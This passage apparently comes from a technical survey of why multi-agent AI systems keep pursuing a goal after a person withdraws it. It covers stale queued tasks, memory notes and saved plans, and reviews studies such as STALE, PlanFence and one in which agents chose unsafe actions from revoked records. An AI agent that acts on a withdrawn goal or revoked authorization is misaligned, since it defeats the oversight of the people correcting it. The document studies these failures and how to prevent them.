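The delay d includes the wait in the inbox, the time the model takes to decide what to do, and the time the purge takes. Steering shortens only the wait in the inbox. Once d reaches Q/r, which is 16 minutes here, there is nothing left to purge. That could easily happen if the orchestrator had called a tool that waits for the mailing to finish, because a steering message that has to wait for the current tool call would arrive after the last email. A mail service that sent 500 emails a minute would empty the queue in about 38 seconds.

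### What a purge leaves behind

A purge may miss tasks that a worker has taken but not acknowledged. CloudAMQP's *FAQ* describes this happening to a user of RabbitMQ, a common broker. The purge removed only the messages that were ready for delivery and left those already with workers. The *Frequently Asked Questions* for Celery, a Python task queue, covers the same problem in an entry on messages that remain after a purge. If workers hold k unsent tasks when the purge runs, the formula becomes N = min(Q, r × d + k). A mail worker that takes 50 emails at a time could therefore send 130 more false notices instead of 80.

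Some of those tasks can also return to the queue after the purge. Kowalik (2015), in *Messages Stuck in Unacked*, asked what happens to a task when its worker dies partway through, and Michael Klishin replied that the broker puts unacknowledged messages back in the queue when a worker's connection drops. An operator who purges first and then shuts down the workers may therefore find old tasks waiting again. CloudAMQP recommends closing the worker's channel first, so that its messages return to the queue, and purging after that. (If a worker had sent an email without acknowledging it and the operator skips the purge, the customer may get it twice.)

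Retries cause a similar problem. If the mail server is busy, the worker may hold an email and try again in ten minutes, so the email isn't in the queue when the purge happens. In the forum discussion *How to purge scheduled tasks?*, one Celery user suggests workers have probably already reserved retried tasks, and recommends revoking them individually. Others recommend stopping Celery before purging.

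When a goal changes, scheduled jobs usually have to be cancelled separately. In Claude Code, the timing of jobs can make it hard to tell whether a cancellation has worked. The software deliberately delays most recurring tasks, by up to 30 minutes for an hourly one, so an hourly job that hasn't run by ten past the hour may still be active. Recurring tasks expire after seven days, but they run one last time before the software deletes them. The cloud jobs described in Anthropic's *Web scheduled tasks* don't need an open session, so a correction typed into a conversation would not normally be in their context.

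Claude Code's built-in maintenance prompt permits irreversible actions, such as pushing code, only when they continue something the conversation has already authorized. The old authorization remains in the conversation after a redirection, so this safeguard also depends on the model recognizing that the person has since withdrawn it.

Tasks can create other tasks. Suppose each price-rise email, once sent, schedules a message for the following week that begins "Your new price is now in effect". By the time of the purge, 160 emails have gone out, 80 before the correction and 80 after, so the scheduler holds 160 follow-ups that purging the email queue doesn't delete.

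If k tasks survive a purge and each task, including the new ones, creates m more on average, the survivors lead to k × m/(1 − m) further tasks when m is below 1. For example, five survivors with m = 0.5 lead to five more tasks. When m is 1, the work never ends. Claude Code has a version of this in its self-paced loops, where each run schedules the next. If a run neither schedules another nor explicitly stops the loop, the software schedules one more run for about 20 minutes later. The loop ends if that run doesn't schedule another either.

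Cancelling one task can cause another to start. *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026), a preprint, describes a system in which a manager model divides work into subtasks, some of which wait for others to finish. If the manager cancels a running subtask without removing it from the plan, the subtasks that depend on it go ahead as if it had finished. For example, cancelling "raise the prices in the billing system" this way could trigger "tell customers that their new price is in effect". If the manager removes the subtask from the plan, it must also rewrite the dependencies of any subtasks that were waiting for it.

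### What a purge destroys

A purge also deletes work that the new goal needs. The 240 unsent emails contain the addresses of customers who should receive a renewal reminder and don't need a correction. If the company deletes these emails and has no other record of who received the false notice, it can't tell which customers need a correction. A purge also deletes any invoices or password resets in the same queue.

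Rolling back a run, like starting a new session, can remove the record that would prompt the agent to correct the notices already sent. LangChain's *Rollback Concurrent* explains that the rollback option deletes the first run from the database, so nobody can restart it. Codex has a request that drops recent turns from the agent's context, which can remove the same record.

Time limits are even cruder. The preprint *When "No Worries" Went Wrong* describes robot software that sometimes dropped tasks simply because they were old, and criticizes this because it risks forgetting an obligation that still matters. Claude Code's seven-day limit eventually stops a forgotten loop, but a stale task can run for the full week, and the limit can also end a task that is still useful.

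### Checking each task when a worker takes it up

Instead of purging tasks, the system can leave them in place and have the worker compare each one with the current goal just before starting it. This also catches retries, scheduled jobs and tasks created after the change, provided each carries a record of the goal it came from. The only outdated tasks that still run are those that passed the check before the goal changed. A mail worker that checks before every email could therefore send one outdated email, while one that checks only when it collects a batch of 50 could send up to 50.

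This check doesn't help when the orchestrator is slow to read its inbox. If only the orchestrator can update the record of the current goal, and it reads the correction after 4 minutes, 80 emails will pass the check in the meantime because the recorded goal is still "price rise".

A pause would deal with that delay. The software can stop handing out tasks as soon as a message arrives, before any model has read it, and resume once the orchestrator has decided how the message affects them. If it doesn't affect them, all 320 emails go out 4 minutes late. That matters little for a marketing email, but a payment due within those 4 minutes might need different treatment.

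Rechecking a queued task may not catch a changed goal. *Nexus* rechecks queued requests before their turn begins, but it checks authority, the execution context, and funding or pricing. The 320 emails could pass all of these checks, since the company is still allowed to email its customers and can still pay for it.

Comparing labels is quick and would reject every task marked "price rise", but on its own it doesn't show that the addresses are worth keeping. A language model could make that judgment for each task, but this would take up to 320 extra model calls and lead to some mistakes, given how often the models in IntentFlux misread a changed request.

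*When "No Worries" Went Wrong* proposes recording three things for each consequential request: the operation, its intended outcome, and whether the commitment is still open. For one email, the operation is "send this text to this address" and the outcome is "the customer knows about the price rise". After the redirection, that outcome is no longer a goal, so the system can close the commitment and keep the address. The preprint acknowledges that maintaining these records takes effort.

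Purging the queue is simpler and works well enough when every task in it belongs to the abandoned goal, workers take one task at a time, and there are no retries, timers or dependent tasks. Otherwise, it is safer for workers to check each task against the current goal when they pick it up, especially if the system pauses the queue while the orchestrator sorts the work. The goal can still change between that check and the task's effect, so some designs also reject outdated work at the moment it would take effect.

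## Persistent memory that keeps or restores the old goal

The price-rise system still has its memory note after someone empties the queue. Suppose the note reads "Prices go up 8% on 1 June; notify all 400 customers." Unless the note is also corrected, the next session starts with the abandoned goal.

Most tests of outdated memory use facts and preferences about users, such as where someone lives or how they get to work, so applying the results to an agent's goals is an inference. Redirection is easier in one respect, because the person usually says outright that the goal has changed, while the user in the largest test discussed below never states the change. Notes that the agent derived from the old goal are closer to what that test measures, because a message such as "there will be no price rise" doesn't mention the notes, and the agent has to infer that they are outdated.

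### When the correction never reaches memory

*Forget the Lineage* (2026), a preprint on deleting agent memories, describes how memory software such as mem0 works. When new messages arrive, the software finds stored notes with a similar meaning and gives them to a language model along with the messages. The model then writes new notes, which may be extracted facts, updates to older facts or summaries of a session. In one run, a model wrote 967 notes from 2,795 turns of conversation.

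A correction gets into memory only if the model writes a note about it. The session may end before that happens, or the model may treat "scrap the price rise" as an instruction for the current job and save nothing.

The software can also reject a correction that an agent tries to save. In the preprint *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) tested MemClaw, a memory service that many agents can write to. MemClaw rejects any note whose text is too similar to an existing one, and it checks for contradictions only after storing a note. Suppose an agent tries to correct "Prices go up 8% on 1 June" to "Prices go up 0% on 1 June". The texts are nearly identical, so MemClaw may reject the correction as a duplicate before checking for a contradiction.

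In a test by Margalit and colleagues, the service rejected 206 of 400 notes written in contradictory pairs. It accepted both notes in 90 pairs and marked the older note as outdated every time. The number of rejections is a poor guide to ordinary use, because the test generator produced repetitive text and the researchers couldn't separate the effect of the repetition from that of the design flaw. They suggest running the contradiction check first.

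### Summaries that keep the goal or lose the correction

If the person deletes the price-rise note, any summary made from it remains. In the preprint *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a made-up secret, combined its records into a summary, and then deleted the original record. When asked one direct question, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B gave the secret in about two thirds of cases. Matched agents that had never received the secret never produced it. The secret's survival is unsurprising because the summary copied the records word for word and the researchers deliberately left it in place.

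In a second, more informative experiment, memory held only the secret's three parts, in separate records, and a public rule for combining them. Three small models reassembled the secret in 62% to 99% of cases. By analogy, separate notes about an 8% increase, a 1 June start date and a list of customers to notify could lead an agent back to the old plan even though no single note contains the whole plan.

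Ding and colleagues describe the same gap in existing memory systems. Some implement forgetting by gradually lowering a note's ranking, so the right search can still retrieve it. Others let the user delete a visible note but keep the summaries derived from it.

A summary can also lose the correction. A model that condenses a month of notes into a paragraph may keep the planned price rise and drop a one-line reversal, as can happen when software compresses a running conversation. *MemShift* (2026), another preprint, reports that language models lose information when they rebuild derived memories, and that the loss depends on the kind of item and on which model writes them.

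### An old note stored beside a new one

*STALE*, a preprint (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026), tested what happens when both the old and the new information are available. Each of its 400 scenarios pairs an old statement with a later one that implicitly makes it outdated. In one example, a user says they cycle to work every day and, months later, mentions a broken leg. Both statements appear in ordinary conversations, among up to 150,000 tokens of unrelated conversation.

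In half the scenarios, the two statements conflict directly about the same fact. For example, a user who lived in Seattle sets up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the other half, a change in one fact affects another, as the broken leg affects the commute.

Each scenario comes with three questions, making 1,200 in total:

- **State resolution:** the question asks outright whether the old statement still holds, such as whether the user still cycles to work.
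- **Premise resistance:** the question assumes the old statement is true, such as a request for a bike maintenance plan because the user rides every day.
- **Implicit policy adaptation:** an open request mentions neither statement, but a good answer depends on the new one. An example is a request for this week's commuting plan.

Chao and colleagues also examined LightMem, the best of the five existing memory tools they tested. When the new statement arrived, LightMem retrieved the three most similar notes, and the old note was among them in 60.5% of cases. The model marked only 3.3% of those old notes as needing an update. The rest stayed in memory beside the new information, with nothing to show which was current.

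The old note then had an advantage in retrieval. When questions asked about the old statement outright, the old note ranked first in 88.2% of cases and the new note in 5.2%. Memory software ranks notes largely by similarity of meaning, and a question about cycling is closer to a note about cycling than to one about a broken leg. Likewise, an agent writing a June newsletter might search for "June prices" and find the price-rise note ranked well above "send a renewal reminder instead."

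With open requests, the old note ranked first in 25.5% of cases and the new one in 20.2%, a more even split. Even when the new note was among the 20 retrieved, the answer was wrong 78.6% of the time.

### Recognizing an outdated memory without acting on the new one

The language models without memory tools in STALE had both the old and new statements in their context, so their failures can't be due to storage or retrieval. The table shows the percentage correct for direct conflicts before each slash and for knock-on conflicts after it. The last three rows are memory tools, all using GPT-4o-mini.

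| System | Asked outright | False premise | Open request | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 / 69 | 30 / 14 | 71 / 55 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 / 42 | 4 / 3.5 | 39 / 23 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 / 9 | 2 / 2 | 29 / 17 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30 / 9.5 | 0 / 0 | 11 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
| LightMem | 52.5 / 21.5 | 1 / 0.5 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 17.8 |
| mem0 | 17 / 3.5 | 1 / 0 | 22 / 6.5 | 8.3 |
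| CUPMem | 91 / 89 | 78 / 75 | 32 / 43 | 68.0 |

The main finding is that models can recognize an outdated memory and still fail to act on the new one. For direct conflicts, Qwen3.5-27B got 76% right when asked outright but 39% on open requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 92% to 30% when the question assumed the old statement was true. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the test questions and a smaller Gemini model graded the answers, which may have favored Gemini 3.1 Pro, though the grader agreed with human judgments 95.8% of the time. The strongest models tested date from early 2026, and later ones may do better.

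The false-premise result matters for systems with many parts because a part that hasn't received the change will make requests based on the old goal. If the drafting subagent asks another agent for a list of common questions about the June price rise, the other agent has to challenge the request, which is what the models in STALE did worst.

CUPMem, a prototype by the same researchers, reviews its stored notes when new information arrives. It collects the active notes that the new information directly concerns, those in areas it might affect, and a limited number from the rest of the store. A model then decides whether to keep each note, mark it stale, replace it, or mark the current value as unknown. Later answers rely only on notes that are still active.

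With the same underlying model, CUPMem raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. But it answered only 32% and 43% of open requests correctly, so correcting the stored memory did not reliably change behavior. CUPMem depends on a fixed set of categories for facts about a person, and a company's agent would need different categories for its goals. It cost about $0.37 per scenario, compared with $0.02 for LightMem.

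### Checking the draft before it is used

In the preprint *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, Sun and He (2026) add a check after the model drafts its answer. Their tool, StateAuditor, addresses a weakness in ordinary fact-checking, which looks for false claims in a text and so can miss a weekend plan that suits the wrong city without naming it.

They say that a draft d depends on a fact a if changing a would change the substance of d, whether or not d mentions a. If Dep(d) is the set of all such facts and S(d) is the set of those the draft states, then for open requests

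S(d) ⊆ Dep(d),

and the outdated facts are often in Dep(d) but not in S(d). A GPT-5.5 checker that worked from the draft found the outdated assumption in 88% of cases when the question asked about it outright, but in only 38% of cases with open requests.

StateAuditor therefore also works in the other direction, from memory to draft:

1. It retrieves dated statements from memory and works out which facts have changed.
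2. A model checks whether the draft is consistent with the current value of each changed fact.
3. A model proposes a specific change, such as "Seattle to Austin", and supplies a quotation for the old value and one for the new.
4. Ordinary code checks that each quotation matches at least 80% of its words to a single memory entry, and that the entry for the new value is later.
5. If the change passes, a model rewrites the draft to fit the new value.

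On STALE, retrieval alone scored 0.395, an earlier version of StateAuditor without steps 3 and 4 scored 0.686, and the full version scored 0.736. The 95% confidence interval for the gain of the full version over the earlier one is 0.029 to 0.072. A control with the same evidence and the same number of model calls, but without the proposed changes, scored 0.692, so the gain comes mostly from having a model name the change explicitly. The check in step 4 made almost no difference to accuracy, with a score on 100 scenarios of 0.733 with it and 0.740 without it.

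StateAuditor produced no significant gain on a harder set of 120 scenarios. In its most accurate setting, it also rewrote 80% of answers that had no conflict to fix, mostly by adding an unnecessary question for the user. A repair-only setting lowered that rate to 3% and scored 0.723 on STALE.

StateAuditor leaves the old note in memory, so every later draft needs the same check. If the agent takes actions, the check also has to run before each one.

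*Memory, Know Your PLACE* (2026), a preprint, notes that an agent can answer correctly from nearby context while obsolete information is still active in its memory. An orchestrator that has just read "there is no price rise" will probably answer a question about it correctly, even if its memory is out of date. Asking again in a new session is a better test of its memory.

### How shared memory spreads a stale note

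*Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* (Yu, Ni and colleagues, 2026), a position paper, compares agents sharing one memory with each agent having its own. Agents that share a memory can overwrite each other's notes or read outdated ones, while copies in separate memories drift apart unless the software synchronizes them. Yu, Ni and colleagues add that nobody has formally defined consistency for memory used by several agents.

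In a shared store, the price-rise note can reach an agent that never saw the original instruction. Suppose the company starts a customer-support agent a week after the redirection. It searches for June prices, finds the note and tells a customer to expect an 8% rise. It has seen neither the person's first request nor the change of mind, so it has no reason to doubt the note.

Margalit and colleagues call this failure stale propagation, meaning that an update doesn't reach all the agents that use the memory. In MemClaw, agents in the same group found a newly written note in 117 of 120 cases. The three misses seem to have happened because similar notes ranked higher. In a separate test of eight notes, every note turned up in the first search after the service saved it, with a median delay of 0.83 seconds. A stale note would spread as quickly as a correction that the service accepted.

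MemClaw took up to about six seconds to mark a contradicted note as outdated, and both versions could be active until it did. After a 20-second wait, none of 200 trials returned two active versions. The evidence is less clear on how well MemClaw keeps notes within a group. Agents outside the group found a note in 0 of 80 searches in one experiment and in 72 of 164 in another. MemClaw's developers ran these tests and didn't compare it with other services.

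Even a fully updated store doesn't change what agents have already read. If the billing subagent loaded the price-rise note before the correction, the old text stays in its context until it receives the new information.

### Overwriting, marking and cascading

Memory software can rewrite an outdated note in place, or keep it and mark it as superseded on a certain date. It can also mark the notes that depend on the outdated one, which is called cascading invalidation.

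In the preprint *PACMI*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested cascading invalidation in 100 small cases with three questions each. Each case has six stored notes. Three form a chain in which the first supports the second, and the second is used in the third. The other three stay valid throughout. New evidence then replaces the first note in the chain.

In the price-rise case, such a chain might be:

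- "Prices go up 8% on 1 June" (the original note)
- "June revenue will be about 8% higher" (a conclusion from it)
- "Hire another support worker in June" (a decision based on the conclusion)

PACMI would mark the original note as superseded, the conclusion as needing verification and the decision as historical only, without deleting anything. The marks lower the notes' rank in searches about the present and raise the rank of the older notes in searches about the past. PACMI also separately checks the question for outdated assumptions and, if it finds one, adds the old and new facts to the prompt.

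The 300 questions covered the current situation, a false premise and the past. PACMI made 3 errors, compared with 29 for the best alternative. PACMI answered all the questions about the past correctly, but the method that rewrote notes in place got only 42% of them right because the rewriting had destroyed the earlier values.

The evidence for cascading itself is weaker. Without it, PACMI made 11 errors instead of 3, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.057). The cases were so small that the model nearly always received the new evidence anyway. Removing the check for false premises and the extra prompt text it triggers had a much larger effect, raising errors on false-premise questions from 3 to 50 out of 100.

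Wang and colleagues also supplied the links between notes, which a real system would have to infer or record. *MemShift* warns that a list of what a model had read when it wrote a note doesn't reliably show what the note depends on. Repair can be difficult even with correct links. According to *MEMOREPAIR* (2026), a preprint on repairing chains of memories, a repaired item may fail validation, and some repaired items can't go back into use until others are ready.

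| Method | Effect on the price-rise note | What it loses or misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overwriting | The text becomes "There is no price rise" | The earlier decision, which explains the 80 notices already sent |
| Marking as superseded with a date | The text stays, with a mark and the date of the reversal | The revenue forecast and the hiring decision stay active |
| Cascading invalidation | The note and its dependents all get marks | Dependents with no recorded link stay active, and a wrong link can put a valid note out of use |

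A more thorough approach would be to delete everything derived from the old goal. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026), a preprint on erasing chatbot memories, counts a deletion as correct only if every message the model derived from the deleted one is also gone. That standard makes sense for private data, but here it would remove the list of customers who need a correction. When a goal changes, a better default is to keep the old entries with dated marks and flag the notes that depend on them for review.

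### How a deleted goal comes back

Suppose the orchestrator deletes the price-rise note at 10:00 and saves the correction. The billing subagent, which hasn't received the change, finishes its job at 10:05 and saves the note "Billing updated for the 8% rise on 1 June." The old goal is now back in memory, in different words and with a later time than the correction. Software that uses the newest note would choose the old goal, and dated marks don't help unless each note also records which version of the goal it came from.

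*Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026), a preprint, measured this effect with nine models in nine scenarios. It is closer to the price-rise case than the tests of user facts are, because it scored whether agents chose an unsafe action based on revoked records. When the revoked records were still available, agents chose the unsafe action in 358 of 810 runs. A filter that kept those records out of retrieval cut this to zero.

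The experimenters then took runs in which an agent had already made the unsafe choice and saved that decision to memory through the system's normal process. The filter blocked the revoked record but not the agent's own account of what it had done, and the unsafe choice came back in 7.5%, 7.8% and 12.8% of cases at three successive later steps. When the experimenters instead wrote the decisions directly into the memory store, all 356 became current records with no sign that they were based on revoked information.

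Saleh and colleagues tested one defense, a filter that keeps a coded fingerprint of deleted text and rejects any new note that matches it. The match must be exact, so a note that differs only in capitalization gets through, and the filter would not stop the billing subagent's note. It also can't remove copies that are already in memory. In their tests, removing or rebuilding every summary that drew on the deleted record reduced recovery of the secret to zero, but the benchmark had a complete list of each summary's sources.

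Old notes can also return from storage that agents don't normally read. *Forget the Lineage* reports that backups keep deleted memories and that version 2.2.1 of mem0 copies the text of a deleted memory into a history table. An operator who restores a backup made before the redirection would bring back the price-rise note and lose the correction.

It is safer to stop or redirect every agent that can write to the memory store before cleaning it. If the orchestrator cleans the store while the billing subagent is still working toward the old goal, the subagent can save another copy of that goal afterward.

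## Saved plans built on a goal that no longer holds

Correcting the memory store may leave the old goal in a saved plan. Suppose someone has replaced the note about the price rise, so memory now holds only the instruction to send a renewal reminder. The orchestrator's saved plan still includes a step for changing the price page. A new agent that takes over can read the newest instruction and the newest plan, find nothing marked as outdated, and change the prices because that is the next step.

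A rule such as "always use the latest version" doesn't help, because the saved plan is the latest version, but the orchestrator based it on a request that the person has since withdrawn.

### Current information and current plans

The preprint *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (Chen, Wang and Brinton, 2026) illustrates the failure with a cancelled order. A planner agent reads the third version of a requirement and saves a plan to ship the order. A cancellation then produces a fourth version of the requirement, but nobody replaces the plan. An executor agent retrieves the latest requirement and the latest plan, which is still based on the third version, and ships the order anyway.

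To detect this, the system has to compare three versions of the requirement:

| Symbol | Meaning | In the shipping example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| F | The version the planner used to make the plan | r₃ |
| C | The version the executor has now | r₄ |
| H | The current version, according to its owner | r₄ |

Only the owner may change the requirement. An action has observation currency if the executor's information is up to date (C = H). It has derivation currency if the plan's inputs are still current (F = H). If the action depends on several inputs, F = H must hold for each one. In the shipping example, the executor's information is up to date (C = H), but the plan relies on an outdated input (F ≠ H). An ordinary freshness check compares only C with H, so it would let the order go out.

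A plan can also be more current than the executor's information. This happens when the planner has already made a new plan from r₄ but the executor's copy of the requirement is still r₃.

Liu, Fang and Qian (2026) studied outdated information of this kind in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*. In their example, an agent reads in a shop's settings that free shipping starts at an order total of 100. Someone lowers the threshold to 50, and the agent later answers that an order of 60 doesn't qualify. Their tool, Concord, links each piece of text the agent has read to its source. When the source changes, Concord updates the text or removes it and requires the agent to read the source again.

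Concord was tested on 40 questions, with the relevant files changed just after the agent had read them. Without help, three models recovered the right answer in 20, 15 and 24 cases. An alert naming the changed file raised this to 26, 23 and 31, and Concord raised it to 40 for all three. But Concord repairs what the agent has read, which makes C equal to H. Any plan the agent had already saved based on the old threshold would still need its own check.

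### How PlanFence checks a plan

Chen and colleagues built a tool called PlanFence that compares all three versions before a protected action, which is one that the application holds back until a check has passed. It works as follows:

1. When an agent saves a plan, the application's code attaches the exact ID of each record that it gave the model for planning. These IDs are called parent links.
2. When a protected action is ready, the code notes which version of each relevant input the executor has. This gives C.
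3. PlanFence follows the parent links back from the plan to those inputs, which gives F. If a link is missing or leads to conflicting versions, it blocks the action.
4. It asks the owner of each input for the current version, which gives H.
5. If F = C = H for every input, PlanFence releases the action. Otherwise it fetches any current records that the executor lacks and requests a new plan.
6. The model makes a new plan from the current records, the code attaches new links, and PlanFence checks again. If there is another mismatch, it blocks the action.

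In the shipping example, step 3 finds r₃ and step 4 finds r₄. The executor already has r₄, so PlanFence requests a new plan without fetching anything. The model then plans from a requirement that includes the cancellation.

The links can pass through other records. For example, if the planner worked from a review of the requirement, PlanFence follows the link from the plan to the review and then to r₃. It stops at the first version of the requirement it reaches on each path, because r₄ may link to r₃ as its predecessor, and following that link would make every revised requirement look outdated.

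PlanFence explores every path, however. Suppose an agent plans the renewal mailing from the new instruction but includes a customer message that the drafting subagent wrote for the price rise. One path leads to the new instruction, and another leads through the draft to the old one. PlanFence would find both instructions and block the mailing, whereas a search that stopped at the first match might find only the new one and approve the mailing.

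### Which checks caught the stale plans

The first experiment tested whether existing software could detect a stale plan if it had the right information. S-Bus, an earlier tool, logs what an agent reads during a session and, before the agent acts, checks whether any of it has changed. Chen and colleagues replayed 30 recorded model decisions under different conditions. The table shows how many of the 30 changes each method detected.

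| Method | The same session plans and acts | Another agent inherits the plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S-Bus with its session log | 30 | 0 |
| S-Bus with the plan's input versions added | 30 | 30 |
| PlanFence | 29 | 29 |

The executor's session had read only the new requirement, so the S-Bus log contained nothing outdated. When the researchers supplied the versions the inherited plan was based on, the same checking code caught every conflict. S-Bus had lacked a record of what the planner had read. PlanFence gets that record from the links stored with the plan. Its two misses were timeouts during startup.

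In the second experiment, teams of five agents, all running Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, carried out 30 tasks involving reservations, order fulfillment and deployment. The requirement changed once in each task, after planning and before the main action. Agents with only a freshness check acted on the stale plan in all 30 tasks. PlanFence completed all 30 correctly, as did a system that kept the plans and their links in one shared store.

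The 30 failures were close to guaranteed, because the freshness-only executor chose its action before it fetched the new requirement. That order is realistic for some software, but it doesn't show what a model does when it has both the new requirement and the old plan. In a later control, the executor received the new requirement first and chose the right action in 28 of 30 tasks. None of those tasks succeeded, because an auditor agent, which reviewed the result, was still working from the old requirement and took a wrong corrective action. PlanFence avoided this by passing the checked requirement to the auditor.

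The executor did worse in an exploratory set of 30 runs with no check. In 25 of them, it had both the revised requirement and a plan made from the original one. It took the wrong action in 15 of those 25 runs and the right one in 10. Chen and colleagues defined this measure only after looking at the runs. They had planned to measure how often the executor held outdated information, which happened in only 3 runs. They reasonably treat the result as motivation for the later tests. The setups differ too much to say why the model ignored the stale plan more often in the later control.

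In all 30 tasks with an inserted change, the requirement changed before the main action, so none of them tested what happens to finished work. In the price-rise case, PlanFence could stop the next email, but the model making the new plan would have to add a correction for the first 80 customers.

### Announcing every change or checking before every action

The executor has to know the current version to compare F with H. The owner can announce every change to every agent, or the executor can ask the owner just before acting. Announcements add overhead each time an input changes, while checks add it each time an agent acts.

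Chen and colleagues estimate the amount of data sent per protected action as

announcing: W ≈ ρ(N − 1)cₕ

checking: W ≈ νd(cᵣ + cₑ)

Here ρ is the number of changes per protected action, N is the number of agents, and cₕ is the size of one announcement to one agent. For checking, d is the number of inputs the action depends on, ν is the number of times PlanFence runs the check, cᵣ is the fixed size of a query and its reply, and cₑ is the size of the version entry. Checking sends less data when

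ρ > νd(cᵣ + cₑ) / ((N − 1)cₕ).

For example, with five agents, one input, two checks per action, and queries twice the size of an announcement, the break-even point is 2 × 1 × 2 / 4, or one change per action.

The formula covers only data, so the researchers also measured delay. They replayed tasks with five agents over simulated mobile connections, using recorded delays from the AT&T network. The table gives the data sent per action and the median delay per action, excluding the time the model takes to generate text.

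| Changes per action | Delay, announcing | Delay, checking | Data, announcing | Data, checking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 52 ms | 143 ms | 5.8 KiB | 5.8 KiB |
| 1 | 187 ms | 237 ms | 11.6 KiB | 8.1 KiB |
| 4 | 403 ms | 231 ms | 23.5 KiB | 8.1 KiB |
| 16 | 1,196 ms | 227 ms | 65.8 KiB | 8.1 KiB |

The delay from checking hardly grows with the number of changes, because the executor requests the current version only once or twice regardless. Announcing is faster when there is up to about one change per action, and the researchers suggest it as the default in that range.

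Grouping announcements saves time but risks letting stale actions through. At four changes per action, sending announcements after every second unit of work instead of every unit cut the delay from 403 to 333 milliseconds but let through 42 stale actions out of 330. Sending them after every sixteenth unit let through 291.

A person who redirects an agent system once during a mailing of 400 emails makes 0.0025 changes per action, far below the break-even point, so announcing the change is the more efficient choice for human redirection. The agent still has to compare the plan's recorded inputs with the current ones. All the safe methods in these tests did so, and they differed only in how they obtained the current version. An agent that updates its own copy after the announcement but never compares it with the plan's inputs makes the same mistake as the executor that ships the cancelled order.

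Checking before every action would also be practical here. At 143 milliseconds each, checks on the 320 queued emails would add about 46 seconds to a mailing that takes 16 minutes. That delay may be worthwhile if an announcement could get lost.

The amount of data sent also depends on how many records the system checks. With 128 shared records, PlanFence sent 8.1 KiB per action because it checked only the one input the action depended on. Fetching the current version of every record took 81.7 KiB. When an action depended on all eight records in a smaller store, PlanFence had no advantage.

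### What the comparison relies on

PlanFence works only if the parent links are correct and the application declares every input that matters to the action. If the application leaves out an input, PlanFence won't detect changes to it. In the exploratory runs, the plans mentioned the requirement in their text but had no links to it, so no check that relies on links could have worked.

The code logs the records it put in the model's context, including any the model may have ignored, so the model doesn't have to work out what its plan depends on. Logging too many inputs is safer than logging too few, because an extra input can at worst cause an unnecessary new plan or a blocked action.

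PlanFence can block many actions when a plan's inputs change constantly. Chen and colleagues simulated a model that took two seconds to make a new plan while relevant records kept changing. With an average of one change every four seconds, PlanFence completed 16 of 30 actions and blocked the rest. With two changes per second, it blocked all 30, but it completed all 30 when the changes affected only unrelated records. A person won't change the goal that often, but a plan that also lists stock levels or prices as inputs could have this problem.

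As with checks on queued tasks, the recorded goal has to be up to date. In the tests, the owner published each change as a new version of a stored record, but typing a message into a chat doesn't by itself create a new version. Until some part of the system records the change, F = C = H will still be true for a plan the person has already rejected.

A plan can also pass the check and still be bad. In a control where nothing changed, 2 of the 30 recorded decisions were wrong even though all their inputs were current. Inputs can change after the check but before the action takes effect. In the tests with continuing changes, PlanFence released 252 actions, and one of them had an input that changed in the few milliseconds between the check and the action.

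### When an agent should give up a plan

PlanFence requires a new plan after any change to a declared input. Older theories of planning agents are more specific about what justifies dropping a goal. They describe agents in terms of beliefs, goals and intentions, which are parts of a formal model and need not be mental states.

In 1990, Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, defined intentions partly by the conditions for dropping them. In their theory, an agent can hold a persistent goal p relative to a condition q, which is roughly the reason for having the goal. It keeps p until it believes one of three things:

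- p is already true;
- p can never become true;
- q no longer holds.

For the price-rise mailing, the goal p might be "all 400 customers know about the rise" and q "the company is raising prices". The person's message makes q false, so the agent should drop p, even though p hasn't been achieved and still could be.

The condition q can itself be another goal or intention. The agent might intend to edit the price page relative to its intention to announce the rise, and intend to announce the rise relative to the company's decision. If the company drops that decision, the agent loses its reason to announce the rise and then its reason to edit the page, much as invalidation cascades through dependent notes in memory. Cohen and Levesque also let q refer to what another agent believes or intends, and they use this to begin accounting for commitments between agents. For redirection, the most useful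 q may be "the person in charge still wants this".

In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (BDI stands for belief, desire and intention), Rao and Georgeff (1991) compared several degrees of commitment. They built on the philosopher Michael Bratman's idea that intentions are partial plans an agent has committed to carrying out. In the table, φ is what the agent intends to bring about, B means the agent believes something, and G means the agent has it as a goal.

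| Commitment | The agent keeps the intention until | After the price rise is called off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blind | B(φ) | It continues until it believes all 400 customers know |
| Single-minded | B(φ), or not B(φ is still possible) | The same, unless it comes to believe the mailing is impossible |
| Open-minded | B(φ), or not G(φ is still possible) | It stops when the price rise is no longer its goal |

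The person's change of mind directly affects only an agent with open-minded commitment. A blind or single-minded agent could interpret the message correctly and still continue with the mailing, because a withdrawn goal isn't one of its conditions for stopping.

Rao and Georgeff also describe an agent that is open-minded about ends and single-minded about means. It can change its goal, but it won't reconsider how to achieve a goal once it has committed to a method. This comes close to describing the executor with the stale plan. Such an agent accepts the renewal reminder as its new goal but keeps editing the price page, because editing the page is still possible.

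These logical results show what follows from each kind of commitment, not how often real agents behave that way. Language models have no explicit rule for dropping intentions unless a developer adds one. The theories are still useful as a specification. For a saved plan to respond to a redirection, the agent needs a rule to abandon the plan's steps, as well as its goal, when a human withdraws the goal.

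### Bold and cautious agents

An agent that reconsiders its plan before every step would catch a change of goal quickly but spend much of its time reconsidering. Kinny and Georgeff measured this tradeoff in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991). They call an agent bold if it carries out its whole plan before reconsidering and cautious if it reconsiders at every opportunity.

Kinny and Georgeff used a simplified version of the simulated world from *Introducing the Tileworld* (1990), in which researchers could adjust both the robot agent and its unpredictable surroundings. Holes appear on a grid and later disappear, and the agent scores by reaching them in time. Kinny and Georgeff varied how fast the world changed and how long planning took, and compared the agents' scores with the points available.

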